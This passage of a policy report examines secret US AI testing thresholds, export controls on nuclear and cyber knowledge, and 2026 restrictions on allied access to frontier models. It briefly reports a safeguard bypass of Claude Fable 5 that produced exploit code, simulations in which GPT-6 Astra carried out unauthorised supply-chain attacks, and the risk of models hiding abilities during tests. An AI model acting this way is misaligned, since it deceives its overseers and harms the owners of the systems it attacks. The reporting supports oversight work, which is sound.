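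The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, makes the decision in consultation with other officials. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Critics of the order have read it as both.

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners get the model before the public does. The order does not mention allied governments, so a foreign institute that is not a trusted partner might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

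Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but in practice companies may feel they have little choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

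The agencies met their deadline, but the White House did not publish the result. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework explaining the process was unclassified but also not publicly available, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

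For allies, the unpublished framework may matter more than the classified benchmark, because it might contain rules about their access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September the US administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI before a US review, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether either decision followed from the framework.

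### Who checks a secret standard

The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that an adversary who saw it could learn which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that people who develop the models may not learn the models' scores if they lack clearances.

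Mingyan Liu raises a more specific objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argues that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. If the NSA's test overrates one skill and misses another, the agency will probably keep making the same error. The companies may suspect a problem, but they cannot examine the test to prove it.

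To address this, Liu proposes bringing in outside assessors who are allowed to see the secrets. The US has federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that already do classified work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The centres would assess the standards, and the cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

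This would be an improvement, though the centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is the main sponsor of one of Liu's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so a centre with a different sponsor would be better for checking the NSA's work. The remedy would also do little for allies, who would have to trust a second American body whose reports they could not read.

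The other remedy is to publish the threshold. The usual objection is that companies would game it, which is true of some thresholds. Earlier rules and proposals set the threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, commonly 10²⁶ operations in the US and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that a developer can arrange its training to stay below such a threshold. More efficient methods can also produce the same ability with less computation, and additional training that uses little computation can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

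De Mooy proposes that the government keep its AI tests secret but publish the threshold for a review, including the kinds of ability that trigger it and the standard of evidence. A developer could then predict whether its next model would need a review. US export rules for encryption worked similarly for decades. They published the key lengths at which controls applied, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

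De Mooy's argument seems stronger. Suppose the published rule requires a review of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. A developer can honestly avoid the review only by making its model worse at this, which doesn't harm the government. It could also cheat by making the model hide its ability during the test, and publishing the rule might make that more tempting. Keeping the test questions secret still helps guard against cheating, and the government can do that while publishing the general rule.

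### What an ally can learn from a secret test

Suppose US officials tell their British counterparts only that a model is a covered frontier model. The British officials would learn that American specialists consider its cyber skills serious, which is a good reason to test it early and warn the operators of critical infrastructure. They still would not know what the model can do, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, or whether the safeguards were on.

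Several verdicts together reveal more than one does. Suppose AISI gives four public models its own cyber test and they score 30, 45, 60 and 75. If Washington says only the last two are covered, the American threshold probably lies between 45 and 60 on AISI's scale. The estimate fails if the two tests measure different skills, or if the NSA has moved its threshold in the meantime. Anyone with the verdicts and a decent test can make the same estimate, so each verdict Washington shares makes the threshold a little less secret.

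The absence of a verdict is harder to interpret, because a model that is not on the covered list may have scored below the threshold or its developer may never have submitted it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Allies may also have fewer public American results to compare with, since the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. Because the order deals with cyber abilities, a model that is not covered could still be dangerous in biology or nuclear matters.

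An ally could reasonably ask for more than a yes-or-no verdict without asking for the test questions. It could ask for the test date, the exact model version, the state of the model's safeguards and the broad skills tested. These details would usually give an attacker little help, and they would let the ally judge whether the verdict applies to the model its own citizens use. For a cyber benchmark, Washington can legally share all this, and even the benchmark itself, with any ally it trusts with ordinary secrets.

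The options for sharing are much more limited when an AI test covers nuclear weapons. Britain might be able to inspect the test under the 1958 agreement, if lawyers found a way to bring it within the agreement's terms. Japan or Canada could receive an unclassified verdict but not see the secret content behind it. They could write their own test from public material and compare the results, although without weapons expertise they might not know whether they were asking the right questions.

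## Export controls on technical knowledge

An AI test that contains no secrets can still need an export licence. Secrecy law protects information that very few people may see, while export controls cover knowledge that engineers use openly at work, and limit which countries and which foreigners can have it. The controls cover knowledge as well as equipment because refusing to sell a country a reactor pump achieves little if an engineer can email it the drawings and explain how to build one. They cover even the technology of commercial power reactors because these reactors produce plutonium in their spent fuel, as the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

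Companies can easily export knowledge by accident. *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear Power Projects*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, lists meetings, video calls, emails and shared cloud storage among the common pitfalls, and warns that the government can fine companies for unintentional violations. AI systems are another pitfall. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) points out that they may process export-controlled data even if a nuclear operator uses them only on the business side. An engineer who pastes a pump's repair manual into a chatbot could be exporting it if the servers are abroad or the AI company's foreign staff can read the logs.

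### Dual-use technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that may need a licence. It generally controls the technology behind a listed item only if that technology is "required", meaning specifically responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. Suppose the list covers a sensor only if it survives a certain dose of radiation. Instructions for hardening the sensor to survive that dose may need a licence, but instructions for making its ordinary casing do not.

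Most methods for testing AI would probably pass this check, because they measure a system's performance without explaining how to achieve it. Unlisted technology can go to most destinations without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, organisations on a government blacklist and weapons-related uses.

The rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Foreign persons are, broadly, foreign organisations and anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee. Stony Brook University describes a similar rule for releases abroad, called deemed re-exports. If a British regulator shows controlled American technology to an Indian employee, this can count as a re-export to India.

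Agencies also determine a person's nationality differently. The EAR go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a French citizen counts as French. For nuclear technology, the Department of Energy considers every citizenship the engineer holds. An AI institute with international staff could therefore comply with one set of rules and break the other.

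Two exclusions remove a great deal of knowledge from the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the regulations do not cover published technology or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The research exclusion does not extend to controlled technology supplied for the research. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors who intend to publish can also send unpublished drafts to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and organisers of open conferences. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that researchers lose the research exclusion if they let a sponsor approve publication or agree to limit the team by citizenship.

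These exclusions suit academic science better than AI testing. Testers often keep their questions secret, and neither exclusion covers questions that nobody intends to publish. As a result, a laboratory may be free to post a controlled method online but need a licence to send it privately to one trusted ally. The rule makes some sense, because no licence could keep published information from anyone. But it gives a cautious laboratory an incentive to publish more than it should, or to share nothing.

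### Weapons technology

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover items on the US Munitions List. According to Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls*, the regulations apply to defence articles, defence services and related technical data. Technical data is broadly the information needed to design, build, operate or repair a listed weapon. A defence service is help with any of these tasks, including training.

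Few AI tests for the civil nuclear industry would fall under the arms regulations, but some tests of dangerous abilities might. If a test requires a model to improve a missile's guidance system, the answer key could count as technical data under those regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) also warns that military tools for attacking computers may be defence articles.

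The State Department has traditionally read the US arms regulations to mean that a person can provide a defence service using only public information. An American missile engineer might therefore need a licence to coach a foreign AI institute's staff through papers that the staff could download themselves. The department has also argued that posting controlled technical data online can require approval. The regulations exclude fundamental research, but only at accredited American universities, so a company or a government laboratory could not rely on that exclusion.

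### Part 810 and foreign nuclear programmes

The Department of Energy's rule on helping foreign nuclear programmes is known as Part 810, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers unclassified technology for producing nuclear fuel, enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and building or running reactors. For a power plant, this means the reactor, the equipment that controls its power and the parts that contain or control the primary coolant, which carries heat away from the core. It does not cover the diesel generators, the switchyard or other equipment that any power station might have.

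The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) defines assistance to include instruction, training, consulting and "working knowledge". Technical data includes algorithms and computer codes. The department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) adds that there is no minimum amount, so even a short answer to one email can fall under the rule. The rule applies to companies, universities and every government agency except the Energy Department itself. CAISI would have to follow it if its tests contained controlled reactor technology.

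How hard it is to comply depends mostly on the destination. Exporters can send most of this technology to 51 "generally authorised" destinations without seeking permission first, though they must report it. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the latest addition, Thailand, in June. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810*, as of January 2026, lists the IAEA and every foreign country in the international network of AI institutes except Kenya. Singapore joined the list only in September 2025. If the network ran a joint test using controlled reactor data, sharing that data with Kenya would require separate permission.

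Any other destination requires a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium fuel and heavy-water production are so sensitive that they need a specific authorisation even for Britain. A memorandum between governments does not remove the requirement, so a general agreement between AI institutes would not either.

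Exporters have a faster route for safety assistance. An exporter can help an existing reactor in an unlisted country operate safely if the reactor is under IAEA safeguards and the department approves. The department aims to reply within 45 days, but silence does not count as approval. In an imminent radiological emergency, the exporter can go ahead if it has notified the department and the department does not object within 48 hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities*.

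Part 810 does not cover publicly available information or the results of fundamental research. A company can give a foreign customer a seminar based entirely on public regulatory documents. A university can model a new reactor design for a foreign company if it will publish all the results, but it loses the exclusion if the company can remove trade secrets before publication. Unpublished analysis of public information may also need authorisation, which matters for AI testing because much of a tester's skill lies in interpreting results.

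Export controls place a modest burden on most researchers. Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls* advises staff that most of the university's nuclear research needs no federal authorisation. The burden is heavier for a small software firm. In the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), small businesses reported needing up to 40 hours of legal help for a first request. A mistake can cost more than that help, since the maximum civil penalty was $112,131 in 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference*.

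### One test explained to three recipients

Suppose a US laboratory has tested an AI tool that reads the sensors on a reactor's primary cooling circuit and warns operators of faults. The laboratory wants to explain its method to a British regulator, a Brazilian utility and a Chinese university. Part of the method, such as how to choose test cases and count false alarms, is general. The rest relies on unpublished records of how particular coolant pumps fail and on a computer code that simulates them.

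The arms regulations do not apply to any of the three recipients, because the tool is for civilian reactors. They might apply if the laboratory had developed the method for submarines, unless the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already controlled the export. If they did apply, the university would almost certainly get nothing, because the US bans arms exports to China.

The general advice on testing falls under the EAR. It isn't specific to reactors or "required" for any listed item, so the laboratory can probably share it with the regulator and the utility without a licence. The laboratory can probably share it with the Chinese university too, but must first check that the university is not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes several Chinese universities with military links.

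Part 810 probably covers the pump records and the code, since they help people operate and maintain equipment in contact with the primary coolant. Because Britain is a generally authorised destination, the laboratory can brief the regulator without asking the Energy Department first, but it must report to the department within 30 days of starting. The laboratory must also get the regulator to agree not to pass the technology on without the department's written approval.

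Brazil is also on the list, so the same conditions apply to the utility. But if the utility wanted the method for a reactor in another country, the laboratory would have to check that country's status instead.

China is not on the list, so the laboratory would need a specific authorisation before giving the university the pump records or the code. It would need one even if the Chinese researchers came to the United States, because showing them the material there would be a deemed export. The fast route for safety might be open to the operator of a Chinese power plant, but probably not to a university that wants to study the method.

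If the laboratory publishes everything first, the paper falls outside both the EAR and Part 810. The British regulator and the Brazilian utility can use it without any reports or promises, and the Chinese university can download it. But the laboratory must have the right to publish. The pump's manufacturer may own the failure records, and the security details of a real plant may be protected as Safeguards Information.

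Publishing a paper does not exempt every later conversation about it from export controls. The laboratory can explain the paper to the Chinese researchers, but they may ask why it set an alarm at a certain level. If the answer depends on pump data left out of the paper, giving it could require a specific authorisation. The simplest solution is to publish the general method, with answers to the obvious questions, and keep the pump data for recipients in authorised countries. The British and Brazilian engineers would get both, and the Chinese researchers would still learn how to run a sound test.

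### The "intrusion software" mistake

Export controls can also obstruct people who fix security weaknesses, as governments found when they tried to restrict spyware. After the Arab Spring, activists showed that repressive governments had used Western surveillance products against dissidents. Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries at the time, which coordinate their export controls but enforce them through national law. In 2013 the group agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software".

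Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Wassenaar definition covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data or make the computer follow outside instructions. The group controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Just Security warned early on that countries would struggle to write rules that caught commercial spyware without also catching information about vulnerabilities or programs that update automatically.

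The control on technology caused the most trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and sends it to the product's maker. If the maker is abroad, the researcher has exported technology that could help someone develop intrusion software. The exclusion for published information does not apply, because a responsible researcher keeps the flaw private until the maker has fixed it.

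The US proposed its version in May 2015. It went further than the international text by removing existing exemptions and offering none for security research. Officials indicated that sending an exploit abroad or showing it to a foreign colleague might require a licence. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Many commenters feared the rule would discourage well-meaning researchers around the world, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

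The harm the control did is hard to measure. The American objections were mostly predictions, and some came from companies with products to sell. But other countries had already adopted the 2013 wording, and it did visible harm in at least one case. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers disclose flaws to manufacturers in return for prizes, because it was uncertain about Japan's rules.

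In 2016 the US failed to persuade the other members to narrow the text, but it succeeded in December 2017. The new text exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, which broadly means communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. It also exempts software updates that a system's owner has authorised, and limits the software control to programs designed to command and control intrusion software. In The Hill, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who joined the American negotiators, described the changes as important clarifications. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed them because the old wording could also have stopped defenders from sharing the tools that criminals use to run networks of hijacked computers. Hinck was more cautious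 because the basic definition was still broad enough to include legitimate security products.

The US issued a working rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. The rule includes both 2017 exemptions for technology and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, does not restrict exploits as such. A new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send most products that are still controlled abroad without a licence. It generally excludes government users and many private users in countries of concern, such as China, although banks, insurers and hospitals there still qualify. Nobody can use the exception if they have reason to know that the recipient will break into computers without permission.

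Lawyers drafting exemptions for AI security work could likewise base them on the purpose of a disclosure. The same exploit is useful to a manufacturer and to a criminal, so a technical definition can't distinguish the two uses. An exemption for reporting a flaw to someone who can repair it would protect defenders without covering people who supply exploits to criminals, and engineers could understand it without a lawyer.

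But the 2017 wording covers only part of AI security. Telling a developer about a weakness in a model's safeguards, as a red-teamer does, is close to vulnerability disclosure. The term doesn't fit an AI institute that gives an ally a simulated network containing working exploits, because the ally would use the network to measure models rather than to fix a flaw. Under the American rule, the institute could probably still send the network to Britain, either because the British government is not a user of concern or because a general exception covers US government exports. An independent tester who wanted to work with a Chinese university would probably need a licence.

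Any future control on AI testing technology should therefore name evaluation as a permitted purpose alongside repair. Some people would falsely describe their work as evaluation, so the exemption would also need a condition like the US one on unauthorised break-ins. It would be best to settle both before the control takes effect, because the US took more than eight years to turn the 2013 agreement into a workable rule, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time.

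### European, British and Chinese limits

The EU's main export control law, Regulation 2021/821, controls listed technology when someone sends it outside the EU, including by email. It excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Most transfers between member states don't need a licence, but some transfers of the most sensitive nuclear technology do. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a French laboratory can usually explain controlled technology to a Brazilian visitor in Paris without a licence. The laboratory may need one if its help could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Hinck notes that intrusion software has been on the EU's list since 2015. The 2021 regulation also lets governments control unlisted surveillance products that may be used for repression.

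Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU. Its controls on weapons of mass destruction can apply to a conversation inside the country if the speaker knows the technology is meant for such a weapon abroad. Britain also screens many foreign students and researchers before they can work on sensitive subjects, including some nuclear ones, but exempts citizens of the US, Japan, the EU and several other allies.

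China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear technology, along with related technical data. Like the American rules, it can apply when a Chinese person or organisation provides controlled technology to a foreigner, even within China. An exchange between an American and a Chinese laboratory may therefore need permission from both governments.

China also has strict rules for software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make or supply network products have had to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's supplier. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that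 maintains it. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a British company's plant-monitoring software is allowed to tell the company, but not Britain's AISI or nuclear regulator. A British researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer should expect the Chinese government to know about it within two days, probably before a repair exists. The manufacturer still needs the report, because nobody else can fix its product. But if the same flaw affects other companies' equipment, the researcher has good reason to help them prepare repairs before telling the Chinese manufacturer.

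## Export controls on access to AI models

When a tester in London uses an American AI model, the weights stay on a server in the United States and only text crosses the Atlantic. If US law treats this access as an export, the company may need a licence before an allied government can test its model. The US government's position changed several times between January 2025 and November 2026, and no court has settled the question.

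### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first American export control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Most of the rule was about chips. It sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power American companies could send to most of them. It also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Department's control list, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations.

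The rule left out open-weight models, because a licence can't restrict a file that anyone can download. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. Companies could send controlled weights without a licence to organisations based in 18 closely allied countries, including Britain, Japan and Canada, subject to some conditions. Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the international network of AI institutes, were not among the 18, and neither were most EU member states.

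These controls would have done little to hinder foreign testing, even in Kenya, because testers can run most evaluations without the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that the rule controlled weights but not the models themselves.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule did not formally end until November 2026, when a new rule on chips removed the country tiers and the entry for model weights, according to The National Law Review (2026). A company can now probably send closed weights to a British institute without a licence, unless the government has told it otherwise. Few companies would want to, since they could never get the weights back.

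### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both versions before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

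Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The department threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let its own foreign engineers in California use the models. Read literally, it covered AISI's staff too, although they had just helped to test the safeguards.

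Anthropic received the US government's directive by letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both affected models for everyone that night, including Americans.

On 18 June 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask whether his department had followed the public notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade the department to withdraw the requirement.

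A second letter on 26 June restored part of the access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list of organisations at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

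The approved organisations were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. For a few days, a French engineer employed by an approved American company could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards, while an engineer at a company in France needed a licence to use even the safer version.

A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had trained a new safeguard classifier to block the behaviour that had alarmed officials. The company also promised the US government earlier access to important future models and quick warnings about serious weaknesses.

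### Is remote use an export?

The June order rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for concern about this risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the second ground to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

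Both grounds also assume that a company exports something when it lets a foreigner use a model, but the department's own advice suggests otherwise. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies still rely on these opinions, which remain on the department's website. The department reasoned that the customer gets the result of a calculation but not the program that did it, and that description fits a closed AI model used over the internet well.

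Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The department lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This suggests that it did not already have that power.

There is a serious argument on the other side. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how officials have come to see access to a capability as a strategically significant transfer, even if the technology never leaves the country. A foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find software flaws gets much of the benefit of owning it. It could also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and so acquire some of the technology. These risks seem a good reason for Congress to pass the bill, but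 they are weaker evidence that the department had the power in June.

If a nuclear company has trained a model on its own manuals, the model's reply to a foreign tester could be an export of reactor technology under Part 810, even if using the model is not an export.

A court might have settled the main question. On 23 June the American company Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers, but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

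Anthropic won a different case against the government that summer, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* quotes the judge as saying that officials could not genuinely fear sabotage by the company while discussing work with it on Mythos in sensitive areas. The ruling did not decide whether the export controls were lawful.

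Under the published advice, a company that lets an allied institute use its model over the internet is probably not exporting anything. But a government letter can change that for a particular company within hours, and the company is unlikely to risk criminal penalties by ignoring the letter to test the law.

### The security case for the order

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic traced them to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

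David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed the company's response. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Another motive may have been officials' fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to one report based on a single source. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this concern with it.

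Anthropic argued in its defence that Fable 5 had done nothing special. When the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that Anthropic and the US government were applying different tests. Anthropic assumed that a government should control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. The government may have thought a dangerous ability was enough, even if adversaries could get it elsewhere. Hoefer thinks this second test deserves more respect than it gets, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. It is also much easier to apply, since officials need not know what every other model can do. But nearly every leading model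 has some ability that an official could call sensitive. The Diffusion Rule had used a crude version of the first test, exempting closed models weaker than the best open one.

Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report looks strong, because blocking Fable 5 denied an adversary very little if a Chinese model could do the same work. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests and covers only the bypass the company was shown. It does not settle what to do about Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Knowing exactly who was using Mythos 5 was a reasonable aim for a government, and the list attached to the 26 June letter served that aim far better than the 12 June order.

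Neither concern is a strong reason to exclude AISI. Its testers are known to the company and work for an allied government, and they look for bypasses so that the developer can fix them. They could still lose a password or fail to contain a model during a dangerous test. Security conditions would address these risks more directly than a ban based on nationality.

### The British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American firms.

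Anthropic gave no public reason for skipping UK pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had, however, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, and in September the EU's cyber security agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

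On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Business Standard, the stated aim was to ensure that American models were secure before partners received them.

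A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the Americans had already finished their own tests. They may well have, since the request concerned who should test first and was not a permanent ban.

Washington also stood to lose research such as AISI's work on Astra. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, the model had carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) without authorisation. American officials and OpenAI needed to know this, and British taxpayers had paid for the work.

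The administration had reportedly dropped its request by 11 October, although neither it nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, whose story appeared in The Straits Times. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December, includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so AISI's access to Anthropic's most restricted line of models seems to have resumed.

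### A request is not a licence requirement

The June order and the September request both kept foreigners from accessing new models, but only the order was a legal control. It had a written text, a defined scope, penalties and a process for Anthropic to apply for a licence. Members of Congress could ask which law authorised it, and a customer could challenge it in court.

The September request had no published text and no known penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic were legally free to refuse it. AISI could not apply for an exemption because there was no formal rule. It also could not easily have gone to court, since a company may decide for itself not to share an unreleased model.

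In practice, a company may not feel free to refuse a government request. After June, both companies knew the government could follow a request with a letter. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month because two White House offices asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

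With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have left AISI out for commercial or security reasons of its own. The June requirement had ended two months before the launch, and there is no public evidence that officials asked the company to exclude AISI.

AISI would have to respond differently in each case. A licence requirement is a matter for the Commerce Department and lawyers. Only British ministers are likely to get a White House request withdrawn. If the company itself is reluctant, AISI needs a better agreement with it, perhaps one that promises access to every major model. An institute that doesn't know which obstacle it faces can easily spend months negotiating with the wrong people.

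### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access" that also ended the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on the same chips abroad, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The new rule restricts such rentals and is not about evaluations.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power, which is equivalent to around 760 of Nvidia's H100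 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence by treating it as a low-volume order.

The rule affects data centres as well as exporters. If an operator in Malaysia starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese firm, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the operator needs permission even if it bought the chips years ago. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving them. The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops do.

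A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

These controls do not affect AISI's testing of American models, because Britain is on neither list and sending questions to a model is not renting a data centre. Singapore's institute can also keep using American models over the internet. But if it wanted its own advanced chips, perhaps to test open-weight models, its supplier would now need a licence.

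WilmerHale warns that exporters must consider whether a data centre's permitted customers are training models for Chinese companies or providing models to them. The rule might therefore indirectly limit some Chinese use of AI models, although an ordinary evaluation would usually need far less computing power than the threshold.

The rule also does not settle the legal dispute from June, because it controls what owners do with their chips and does not classify using a model as an export. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports the whole rule, since the department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations.

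### What an exemption for government testers would need to say

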